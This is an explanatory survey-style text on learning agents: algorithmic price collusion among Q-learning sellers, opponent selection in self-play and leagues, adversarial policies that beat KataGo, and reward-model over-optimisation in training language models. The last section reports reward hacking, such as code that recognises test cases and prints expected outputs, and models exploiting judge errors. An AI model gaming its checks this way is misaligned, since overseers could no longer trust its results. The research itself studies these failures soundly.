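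Further experiments removed the conditions that make punishment possible or effective. Sellers without memory made only modest profit gains. When the discount factor was 0.35, so that future punishment mattered little, the gain fell to 0.16. This figure overstates the effect, because rounding the competitive price up to the nearest price on the grid would alone produce a gain of about 0.12.

In other simulations, sellers without memory reached high prices. According to Chica and colleagues, Asker and colleagues (2022) found that the result depended on which estimates the sellers updated. Sellers that updated only the estimate for the price they had charged could keep prices close to the monopoly level. Sellers that also updated the estimates for other prices, using the profits those prices would have earned, priced competitively.

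Suppose a seller without memory estimates the value of the high price at 80 and the low price at 70, and its rival charges the high price. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the estimate for the price the seller charges, so the low price's estimate stays at 70 while the seller charges the high price. If the seller also calculates what the low price would have earned, the update target for the low price is $15+0.9\times80=87$, compared with 82 for the high price. After enough of these updates, the low price has the higher estimate and the seller undercuts its rival.

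Differences in exploration may explain why Calvano and colleagues' sellers without memory priced almost competitively while those in Asker and colleagues' study did not. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) describes Asker and colleagues' sellers as having no exploration. Sellers that never try undercutting can't discover that it is profitable. The paper also reports that Asker and colleagues found competitive pricing when they biased exploration towards low prices.

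Both explanations therefore have support, but in different markets. Too little exploration can keep prices high even where sellers cannot punish price cuts. Sellers that have memory and explore for a long time can learn to punish price cuts, and more exploration may then strengthen collusion instead of removing it.

### Sellers that never stop exploring

Constant exploration has a different effect because sellers keep setting some prices at random after they have learned. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Abada and colleagues in which Q-learning sellers did not collude if they explored enough.

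*Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026) describes a threshold that Banchio and Mantegazza derived for this effect. They studied two memoryless Q-learning agents that repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect, which corresponds to charging a high price or undercutting. A parameter $g$ between 1 and 2 sets the value of cooperation. Each agent earns $2g$ if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns $2+g$ and the other earns $g$. At $g=1.7$, these rewards are, in that order, 3.4, 2, 3.7 and 1.7.

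When both agents use the same constant $\epsilon$, cooperation can recur only if $\epsilon$ is below a threshold that rises with $g$. While both cooperate, their estimates for both actions rise, but the estimate for defecting tends to rise faster, and the agents eventually switch to defecting. Once both defect, their rewards drop and the estimate for defecting falls. The estimate for cooperating falls only when an agent tries cooperating. If agents rarely do so, that estimate stays high and both may return to cooperating. With more exploration, they repeatedly try cooperating against a defecting rival, so the estimate for cooperating falls too and they keep defecting.

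The threshold comes from a continuous-time approximation and applies only when exploration rates are equal. Staying below it doesn't guarantee cooperation. In simulations, Conjeaud found no recurring cooperation for $g$ below 1.4, even where the theory allows it. At $g=1.7$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, only some of 1,000 runs reached recurring cooperation.

### Choosing exploration rates independently

These studies of constant exploration assume equal rates, but real competitors would choose their own. Conjeaud analysed a game in which two owners each choose a constant $\epsilon$ for an agent without memory and then collect its long-run average profit. If only one agent explores, the other eventually settles on the competitive price. The exploring agent learns to charge that price too, but loses profit whenever it tries another. If neither explores, their initial estimates can lead them to keep cooperating.

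Conjeaud proved that in every equilibrium of this game in which the owners don't randomise, both earn more than at the competitive price. But the simulations show that competition between the owners can weaken collusion. An agent that explores more than its rival discovers sooner that undercutting is profitable, and can exploit the rival until it reacts. This gives each owner a reason to choose a higher $\epsilon$. In a simulated market with 15 prices, one equilibrium had more exploration than would maximise joint profit.

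Carissimo and colleagues let the owners choose the step size and discount factor as well. They simulated a million pairs of settings, running each pair 40 times for 40,000 periods, and counted profits earned during learning. In the only equilibrium, prices were noisy and slightly above the competitive level. In the most collusive pairs, the two sellers had different settings, and Carissimo and colleagues argue that the owners would have to coordinate to reach those pairs.

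### Meeting unfamiliar rivals

In the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, each seller faces the same rival throughout training. Carissimo and colleagues cite a test by Eschenbaum and colleagues (2021) that paired sellers that had been trained separately. The sellers' high prices gave way to more competitive pricing, even though they had all trained with the same settings.

One likely reason is that each pair learns its own pattern. Calvano and colleagues found that final prices and responses to price cuts varied considerably between runs. Suppose one seller has learned to charge 1.78 and punish any lower price, while another has learned to charge 1.70 with a different rival. When the two meet, the first may treat the second's usual price as a cut and lower its own. The sellers might learn to coordinate again with more training, but they would first have to unlearn these responses.

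In a related test, Calvano and colleagues had one seller enter and leave the market at random, staying for an average of 1,000 or 10,000 periods. The other sellers trained under these conditions, so the changes were not new to them. Even so, the profit gain fell below 0.60, punishments became mild, and many price cuts became profitable.

Using a different algorithm can also disrupt collusion. Bichler and colleagues tested several bandit algorithms, which learn the profit of each price without keeping track of previous prices. Most reached competitive prices. The main exception was the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which adds a bonus to the estimated profit of rarely tried prices and picks the price with the highest total. Prices were high when all sellers used the same version of UCB, though much less so with more than three sellers. When sellers used different algorithms, prices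 quickly became competitive.

UCB makes no random moves, so identical copies may try the same prices at the same time. Each then learns how profitable a price is when its rival charges the same price, but seldom learns what it could earn by undercutting, even if it tries many prices. Bichler and colleagues cite Hansen and colleagues (2021), who found this correlated exploration when observed profits contained little noise.

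### From simulations to real markets

Training time limits what these simulations show about real markets. At the midpoint of Calvano and colleagues' grid, sellers took 850,000 periods on average to settle. According to Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, the average product price on Amazon reportedly changed every ten minutes in 2018. At that pace, 850,000 price changes would take about 16 years. Calvano and colleagues note that prices start to rise much earlier. Firms could also train sellers in simulations first, but those sellers would then face unfamiliar rivals.

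*Artificial Collusion*, a paper in *Management Science*, argues that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective. It also criticises the assumption that competitors commit to the same algorithm and start it at the same time. In their 2025 overview, Bichler and colleagues add that there is little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

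There is some evidence that pricing software raises prices in practice. Bichler and colleagues describe a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024). In local markets with two stations, margins rose by 28 per cent after both adopted pricing software, while margins at stations without a local competitor did not change. This suggests interaction between the programs mattered. But as Chica and colleagues point out, Assad and colleagues could not observe how the software learned, so they can't distinguish learned punishment from too little exploration. The programs may also have raised prices without learning, since Brown and MacKay (2023) showed that simple pricing rules can do so in competitive markets.

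## Which opponents the agent meets in training

Pricing agents that had learned to keep prices high with one rival often failed to do so with another. Agents in zero-sum games have a similar weakness, because they learn to handle only the play they meet in training. Random actions broaden that experience a little by trying moves close to the agent's current play, but a new opponent can expose the agent to a whole strategy it would otherwise never face.

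Suppose beating an agent takes a plan of ten particular moves, none of which the agent's own policy ever chooses. With five actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, random exploration picks each of those moves with probability 0.02. In self-play, the whole plan therefore occurs with probability $0.02^{10}$, or about $10^{-17}$, per attempt. An opponent that already has the plan can use it in every game.

### Littman's soccer experiment

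In *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Littman (1994) compared two learning algorithms and two training opponents in a simple soccer game. Two players move around a four-by-five grid, and the one with the ball scores by carrying it into the goal. Both choose their moves at the same time, and the game carries them out in random order. An attacker who runs into the other player loses the ball. A defender can therefore stop any attack it can predict, so a good attacker has to randomise.

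Ordinary Q-learning ignores the opponent's action and looks for a single best move. Littman's alternative, minimax-Q, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a,o)$ for every combination of the agent's action $a$ and the opponent's action $o$. It then chooses the mixture of actions with the best worst case, which gives each state the value

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{o}\,\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(s,a,o).$$

Suppose an attacker can pass a defender on either side and scores 1 only if the defender guesses wrong. Always choosing the same side scores 0 in the worst case, while choosing a side at random with equal probability scores 1/2 on average.

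Littman trained two agents with each algorithm, one against a random player and the other against a second learner of the same design. Training lasted a million steps, and the learners acted at random 20 per cent of the time. He then froze the four agents and trained a new Q-learning challenger to beat each one. The table gives the share of decisive games each agent won. The last column, calculated from Littman's figures, shows goals scored minus goals conceded over 100,000 steps against the challenger.

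| Agent and training opponent | Against random player | Against hand-written player | Against challenger | Net goals against challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, random player | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% | −1,290 |
| Minimax-Q, second learner | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% | −1,100 |
| Q-learning, random player | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0.0% | −5,500 |
| Q-learning, second learner | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0.0% | −1,200 |

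All four agents beat the random player almost every time, so that test didn't distinguish them. The Q-learning agent that trained with a second learner did best against the hand-written player. Littman found that it had, by luck, learned a defence that worked perfectly against that player. But its attack was deterministic, and the challenger learned to block it completely.

The win rate of zero makes this agent look weaker than it was. It conceded about 1,200 goals to its challenger, while each minimax-Q agent conceded about 2,800 but also scored at least 1,500. It was therefore about as hard to exploit as they were, measured by net goals. The Q-learning agent that trained against random play conceded 5,500. The training opponent seems to have mattered much more for Q-learning than for minimax-Q, although Littman trained only one agent of each kind.

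In theory, minimax-Q learns the same values against any opponent, provided training covers every action in every state. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman discusses the criticism that an uncooperative opponent may keep the game within a small part of the state space, and the agent may then play very badly elsewhere. The agent's random moves can't fully prevent this, because the opponent's moves also affect which states the game reaches.

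### Current and earlier selves

In self-play against only its latest version, an agent always faces an opponent about as strong as itself, but it stops training against strategies it has abandoned.

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues instead drew opponents from earlier in the agent's training. They trained simulated bodies, a two-legged humanoid and a four-legged "ant", to compete in sumo wrestling and other contests. At iteration $v$, each training game used a random version of the opponent from between iterations $\delta v$ and $v$. With $\delta = 0.5$, an agent at iteration 4,000 met opponents from iterations 2,000 to 4,000. The table shows how often agents trained with each value of $\delta$ beat those trained with the other three; many bouts were draws.

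| Opponents in training | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only ($\delta = 1$) | 25% | 34% |
| Last 20 per cent of training ($\delta = 0.8$) | 40% | 36% |
| Last half of training ($\delta = 0.5$) | 63% | 36% |
| All of training ($\delta = 0$) | 35% | 50% |

Both the humanoid and the ant won least often when they trained only against the latest version of the opponent, but the best range of opponents differed between them. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the earliest humanoids make useless opponents because they can't stand up, while even an untrained ant is hard to push out of a small ring. A larger pool can therefore waste training time on opponents from which the agent learns nothing.

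*Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) later found much smaller differences between agents trained against their own latest version and agents trained against random earlier versions. When the two kinds of agent played each other at the board game Gomoku, the better one won about 54 per cent of games. In a simulated robot wrestling game, they were almost level. The benefit of training against earlier versions therefore depends on the game and probably on the rest of the training method.

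Past versions of one agent may also resemble each other too closely. Bansal and colleagues found that, after long training, some agents did well against familiar opponents but poorly against agents from runs with other random seeds. They then trained three policies together, drawing each one's opponents at random from the past and present versions of all three. The best humanoid from this pool clearly beat the best of three humanoids trained separately, but the pool made little difference for the ant.

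### Best responses to a mixture

A designer can also calculate which opponents the agent should meet. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, which works as follows:

1. Start with one random policy for each player.
2. Play every combination of the policies found so far, and record the average results in a table.
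3. Use the table to calculate how often each player should use each of its policies, for example at a Nash equilibrium of this smaller game.
4. Train a new policy for each player against opponents drawn from that mixture, add it to the player's set, and return to step 2.

For example, suppose the first policy in rock-paper-scissors always plays rock. The best response is paper. If rock and paper are the only options, both players should always choose paper, so the next best response is scissors. With all three policies in the set, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no new policy can beat that mixture. If each new policy trained only against the latest one, the best response to scissors would be rock, and the cycle would start again.

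*Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024), a survey, describes the method as combining learning with traditional equilibrium calculation. Other ways of choosing opponents are special cases of it. Putting all the weight on the latest finished policy gives the cycle above, while weighting every past policy equally gives fictitious play, an older method.

An equilibrium mixture may leave out weak or unusual policies, so new agents never learn to deal with them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave each of the $n$ policies in a set a probability of at least $\gamma/n$, where $\gamma$ here sets the amount of exploration. With ten policies and $\gamma = 0.4$, the agent meets each of them at least 4 per cent of the time. This resembles epsilon-greedy exploration, but over opponents instead of actions. In Leduc poker, $\gamma = 0.4$ gave the lowest exploitability of the values they tested, while 0.1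 worked best against fixed, weaker players.

Lanctot and colleagues also measured how much agents depend on their training partners. In a laser tag game, two agents move around a small map and earn a point for each tag. On one map, pairs that had trained together scored 30.4 points on average. Pairs from separate runs with the same settings scored 20.0, which is 34 per cent less. On a larger map, where agents could see less of the game, the drop was 72 per cent.

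A parallel version of PSRO reduced these losses to 5.5 and 15 per cent. On the first map, its agents scored slightly less with their usual partners (28.2 points instead of 30.4) but much more with unfamiliar ones (26.6 instead of 20.0).

This flexibility doesn't guarantee low exploitability. In Leduc poker, PSRO won more from fixed opponents than NFSP, an approximate form of fictitious play, but NFSP eventually became harder to exploit. PSRO also did poorly in most games in Rudolph and colleagues' benchmark. PSRO's table of results grows quickly. With ten policies per player, it covers 100 combinations for two players and 10,000 for four. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) notes that the entries are estimates from sample games.

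### Leagues and exploiters

AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained in a league. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, describe three kinds of agent in it:

- The main agent trains mostly against past versions of itself and meets the toughest ones most often.
- A main exploiter trains only against the latest main agent. Once it has learned to win, it joins the main agent's pool of opponents.
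- A league exploiter trains against the league's whole history to find weaknesses that many of its members share.

A main agent and an exploiter can both receive 1 for a win and −1 for a loss and still have different objectives. If the main agent meets opponent $\mu_k$ with probability $w_k$, and $J$ is the expected return, the two maximise

$$\text{main agent: } \sum_k w_k\,J(\pi,\mu_k), \qquad \text{exploiter: } J(\pi,\pi_{\text{main}}).$$

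An exploiter that beats the main agent 85 per cent of the time is successful even if it loses to every other opponent. Once the exploiter joins the pool of opponents, the main agent loses reward until it corrects the weakness the exploiter found.

As the main agent improves, exploiters take longer to find a winning strategy. Bairamian and colleagues tried to speed this up by changing the exploiter's reward to

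$$r' = r - \alpha\gamma\,\max_{a} Q_{\text{main}}(s',a),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $Q_{\text{main}}$ contains the main agent's own value estimates. The extra term drops out when the game ends. The exploiter therefore earns more by reaching positions that the main agent rates as bad for itself. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.995$, a position that the main agent values at −5 adds about 0.05 to the exploiter's reward.

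An exploiter could collect this bonus indefinitely by staying in such positions instead of winning. To prevent this, Bairamian and colleagues subtract a constant that keeps the added term at or below zero. The result still isn't potential-based shaping, and they acknowledge that it may change the exploiter's best policy. They accept this because the main agent keeps its original reward.

Tests of the method used *For Honor*, a sword-fighting video game, with a reward of 10 for a win and −10 for a loss. An exploiter counted as finished once it won 85 per cent of its duels against the frozen main agent. In 100 hours, a league with the new reward produced 16 finished exploiters, while a league with the ordinary reward produced 13.

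Bairamian and colleagues also trained leagues whose exploiters earned a bonus for landing hits or a penalty for taking them. The main agent that had faced the new exploiters won 66 to 80 per cent of its 1,000 duels against each of the other three leagues' main agents. All four main agents had the same reward, so their opponents' rewards had changed how well they played. But the comparison used only the best run from each league, and duels among these four agents don't show how much a newly trained exploiter could win against them. In the Atari game Boxing, agents learned faster with a simple reward for each hit than with the new reward.

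### Attacks on trained agents

Training a new opponent against a finished agent is a harder test. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Policies* (2020), using agents that Bansal and colleagues had released. In a contest where one humanoid must run past another, their new blocker won 86 per cent of games without learning to stand up. It lay on the ground in positions that made the runner stumble. The runner did much better when it couldn't see the blocker's position, which suggests that seeing the blocker in unfamiliar positions caused most of the falls, rather than physical obstruction. Gleave and colleagues also trained opponents against agents in simulated football and wrestling, with less success in wrestling.

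Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked a much stronger target, the Go program KataGo, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained an attacker that won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe, and then captures it. Human amateurs can beat the attacker, although they would lose to KataGo in ordinary play.

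*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on positions from known attacks, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped known attacks, but new attackers beat all three. One new attacker won about nine in ten games against a version of KataGo trained on positions from known attacks.

A high self-play rating is weak evidence of how well an agent does against the opponent that best exploits it. The attacker that won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo earned an average reward of 0.94 per game, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. KataGo's exploitability is therefore at least about 0.94, close to the value of 1 for a player who always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors. Self-play rarely reveals such a weakness, because an opponent that misjudges the same positions has little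 incentive to steer the game towards them.

### Strong agents without a league

Two recent agents reached superhuman play without a league or a large pool of past opponents. Straka and colleagues trained their Generals.io agent only against its current version, to find out whether a more elaborate choice of opponents was necessary. Sokota and colleagues trained the Stratego agent Ataraxos against itself and reduced the regularisation during training.

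Human players had time to look for weaknesses in both agents. Sokota and colleagues paid Pim Niemeijer $1,000 for his match against Ataraxos, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Niemeijer won only one game, although he could adapt between games and the agent could not. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this a large handicap for Ataraxos.

One of the two strongest human Generals.io players played 256 games against the same fixed network, winning 26 per cent of the first 249 and two of the last seven. These results show no sign that the player found a reliable winning strategy, though seven games is a very small sample.

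These results are good evidence of robustness against people, but KataGo had also beaten strong players for years before a trained attacker exposed its weakness. A program that can play millions of games against a frozen copy of an agent may find flaws that a person would miss in a few hundred.

Regularisation may explain why these agents needed no past opponents, while Bansal and colleagues' wrestlers benefited from them. The wrestlers trained without an entropy bonus, so nothing in their objective kept the policy from becoming narrow. Regularisation kept the two later agents' play more random, which exposed them to more strategies, and it probably also reduced cycling. Generals.io also adds variety by using a new random map for each game. But the games and networks differ too, so a proper test would train the same regularised agent with and without past opponents.

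### Averaging the network's weights

An agent may also retain something from its past without playing against old versions. The averaged weights that played the Generals.io matches combine the previous average with the network's latest weights $\theta_t$ at each iteration $t$:

$$\bar\theta_t = 0.999\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + 0.001\,\theta_t.$$

The averaged agent's mean lead of 65 Elo over the latest version corresponds to winning about 59 per cent of games, and its final lead of 32 Elo to about 55 per cent. But the averaged agent was weaker for the first few thousand iterations. After 1,000 iterations, the random starting weights still made up 37 per cent of the average.

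Straka and colleagues suggest that the later advantage arises because the average smooths out abrupt changes from single updates and may preserve ways of playing against opponents that the latest version no longer meets. It could preserve these only for fairly recent opponents, because weights more than 5,000 iterations old make up less than 1 per cent of the average.

Their tests can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the averaged agent played only the latest version from the same run. If averaging preserves forgotten skills, the averaged agent should have a larger advantage against opponents from several thousand iterations earlier than against equally strong opponents that play in the current style.

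## Reward design in language models trained on feedback

Fixed rules determine the winner of a game of Go, but not which of two summaries is better. To train a language model to write good summaries, developers therefore train a second network to predict human judgements and use its predictions as the reward. The language model can then learn to produce whatever the second network scores too highly, much as a trained attacker learned to steer KataGo into positions that it evaluated incorrectly.

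### From comparisons to a reward

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy. In the simplest setup, the reward comes only after the response is complete.

The training data for the second network, the reward model, usually consists of comparisons. The language model writes two responses to a prompt $x$, and a person marks one of them, $y^+$, as better than the other, $y^-$. The reward model gives each response a score $r$, and the Bradley-Terry model turns the two scores into a probability:

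$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)]}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model to lower the loss $-\log P$, averaged over all comparisons. If the preferred response scores 2 and the other scores 1, the predicted probability $P$ is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the person had chosen the other response, the loss would be 1.31, and training would push the two scores towards the opposite order. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same number to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the loss.

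People don't always prefer the better response, and the formula allows for that. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) drew 300,000 simulated judgements from the formula, and about a third favoured the response with the lower true score.

### The KL penalty

The language model then trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot|x),\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\bigr),$$

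where the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a copy of the language model from before this stage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual loop. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, the reference model supplies the penalty, and PPO updates the policy. In practice, the penalty subtracts $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward of each response. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference model loses 0.23.

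The best policy under this objective has the same form as in magnetic mirror descent, with the reference model as the magnet and $\beta$ as the temperature:

$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

An error in the reward model affects the policy more when $\beta$ is smaller. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Suppose an apology adds 1 point and the reference model apologises in 10 per cent of its responses. The best policy then apologises in 23 per cent of its responses at $\beta = 1$ and in 94 per cent at $\beta = 0.2$.

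The same formula leads to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Solving the formula for the reward gives $r = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every response to a given prompt. That term cancels when two responses are compared, so the designer can substitute $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

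### Rewards that a program can check

Some tasks have answers that a program can check. For a mathematics problem, a verifiable reward might be 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, it might be 1 if the code passes a set of tests. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that this gives a precise signal without the need for a learned reward model.

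A common algorithm for such rewards is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses. The advantage of a response is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The rest of GRPO is much like PPO, including the clipping.

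When answers can be checked, there is less reason to keep the trained model close to the reference model, and some designers drop the KL penalty. But a check covers only part of what the designer cares about. A correct final answer earns the full reward even if the reasoning was wrong, and so does a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected outputs.

### How a fixed judge resembles an opponent

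Training against a fixed reward model or test suite resembles training an exploiter against a frozen opponent. In both cases the optimiser searches for weaknesses in a target that doesn't adapt, so training doesn't cycle as it can when both sides learn.

The comparison has limits because the judge and the language model aren't playing a zero-sum game. Early in training, the judge's score and the user's benefit usually rise together. In a zero-sum game, the designer can measure a policy's weakness with the same reward that the players train on. In training on feedback, the weakness is the gap between the judge's score and the response's true quality, and nobody observes that gap directly.

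Whether the model finds an error in the judge also depends on what the model already tends to write. A response with a probability of one in a million will probably never appear in training, however highly the judge would score it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty checks, notes that a model too weak to produce the response that triggers an error can't exploit it. It also cites an experiment in which Meta's Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after priming, while models of similar size from Alibaba's Qwen family did not.

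Designers can update the reward model as the policy changes, which makes it more like an opponent that learns. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes giving the reward model access to the policy's internal activations so that it can adapt to new patterns. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows the damage from reward hacking, but each round brings a smaller gain.

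### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a policy learns to score higher on an imperfect reward model. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

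They used two methods of optimisation. One was PPO. The other, best-of-$n$, leaves the language model unchanged, generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the initial policy, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. Both curves rise, reach a peak and fall. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = a/2b$, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. With made-up values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, reinforcement learning would peak at a distance of 4.5 and be back where it started at 12.2.

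Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then accurately predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold at very small distances, where its slope would be infinite.

For true quality to fall as the proxy score rises, the proxy's errors must be larger or more systematic in the unusual responses that optimisation favours. Random errors alone can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for a high score then selects equally for both, so quality rises by half a point, on average, for each extra point of score, and never declines.

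Larger proxy reward models gave higher peaks. Larger policies gained less, partly because they started out better, but a policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also about the same for the two policies.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty did not raise the gold reward at any given KL distance from the initial policy. It made the policy stop moving away from that starting point sooner, so they compare it to early stopping, though they caution that the result may depend on their settings. The penalty limits the damage a flawed reward model can do, but in these experiments it didn't make the policy any more likely to improve real quality instead of exploiting the reward model's errors.

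DPO and related methods drop the reward model but still suffer from overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits the results of these methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward. Correcting for response length did not eliminate the decline in performance and may have made it worse.

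### More comparisons

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but no simple formula for how much. Aouad and colleagues derived one from an idealised model in which the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the policy may move a KL divergence of at most $K$ from the reference and the data contains $M$ comparisons, the gain in true quality is at most

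$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The two terms correspond to two limits. A policy that stays close to the reference can't select strongly among responses, however good the judge. A policy free to move anywhere can select only as well as the comparisons allow.

Because of the logarithm, collecting more data helps only slowly. For large $M$, ten times as many comparisons justify increasing $K$ by only about 2.3. A larger increase gives the policy room to exploit the judge, with little prospect of a real gain.

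Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, raising the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000. A straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in the highest gold reward. For the smallest proxy, a line in $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for slow growth. All the tests selected or reweighted responses from a fixed language model, so they don't show that a policy trained step by step would follow the same law.

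### Newer judges and larger policies

Many newer reward models are language models that write a verdict, sometimes after reasoning in text. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared judges that reason first with judges that answer immediately. They used Qwen3 models on a creative writing task, with judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and policies of 0.6 to 8 billion. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge picked one, and DPO updated the policy. A gold judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on readers' votes for stories on Reddit, rated the results.

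On a fixed set of stories, the reasoning judges at every size agreed with the gold judge more often than the judges that answered at once. But the policies trained with the reasoning judges reached a lower peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons, and their peaks averaged 126 Elo lower across all eight. Even among versions of the same reasoning judge, a checkpoint with 79.2 per cent accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3 per cent.

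A judge's accuracy on a fixed set measures how often it is right about ordinary stories, but training depends on how it scores the stories the policy learns to write. On those stories, a few consistent errors can matter more than many scattered ones.

Larger policies benefited from judges that answered immediately, and the 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest ratings. With a reasoning judge, larger policies declined sooner. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best at the end, around step 460. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' earlier finding that policies of different sizes peak at the same distance from the reference. Raychev and colleagues counted steps instead of measuring distance, and a larger policy may move further from the reference with each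 step.

Enlarging the judge helped even when it was already bigger than the policy, and so did weakening the KL penalty. In runs of about 260 steps, the highest gold rating was roughly 380 Elo at $\beta = 0.1$ and more than 1,100 at $\beta = 0.002$. Those runs may have ended before over-optimisation set in, so they don't show that such a weak penalty is safe for longer training.

The study's main weakness is that its gold judge also answers immediately and comes from the same family of models, so it may share the preferences of the judges that seemed better. When a different Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred those from policies trained by the judges that answered immediately in only 42. The highly rated policies had also become repetitive, and in one case 94 per cent of the stories began with the same line.

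### Rewards for steps, length and format

As in a long game, a single reward at the end of a response doesn't show which tokens mattered. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. With process rewards, each step of a solution instead gets its own score, usually from a reward model trained to judge steps.

Adding up such scores can create the same problem as the bonus for recapturing a flag. Suppose each sound step earns 0.9 and a correct final answer earns 1. A correct solution with five sound steps earns 5.5, but adding five sound but useless steps raises the total to 10.

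A potential-based version rewards progress instead. The potential is the estimated chance that the model will finish correctly from the text so far. If that chance goes from 0.4 to 0.6, drops to 0.3 after a mistake and rises to 0.9, the three steps earn 0.2, −0.3 and 0.6. A step that doesn't change the chance earns nothing. When the response ends, the model loses the remaining 0.9. The shaping rewards then add up to −0.4, which depends only on the prompt, so the best policy stays the same, as in games.

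This version helps only if the algorithm uses the rewards step by step. If GRPO adds them up for each response, every response to the prompt gets the same −0.4, and subtracting the group's average removes it.

A penalty per token can make it best for a language model to give up, just as a penalty per step can make it best for a game-playing agent to lose on purpose. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and each token subtracts 0.001, a correct answer of 1,500 tokens scores −0.5 and a wrong answer of 10 tokens scores −0.01. Giving a bonus for brevity only when the answer is correct avoids this. Even without a length reward, the form of GRPO that Wu and colleagues use divides each response's contribution by its length. Each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the correction it would get in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, so training discourages long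 wrong answers less than short ones.

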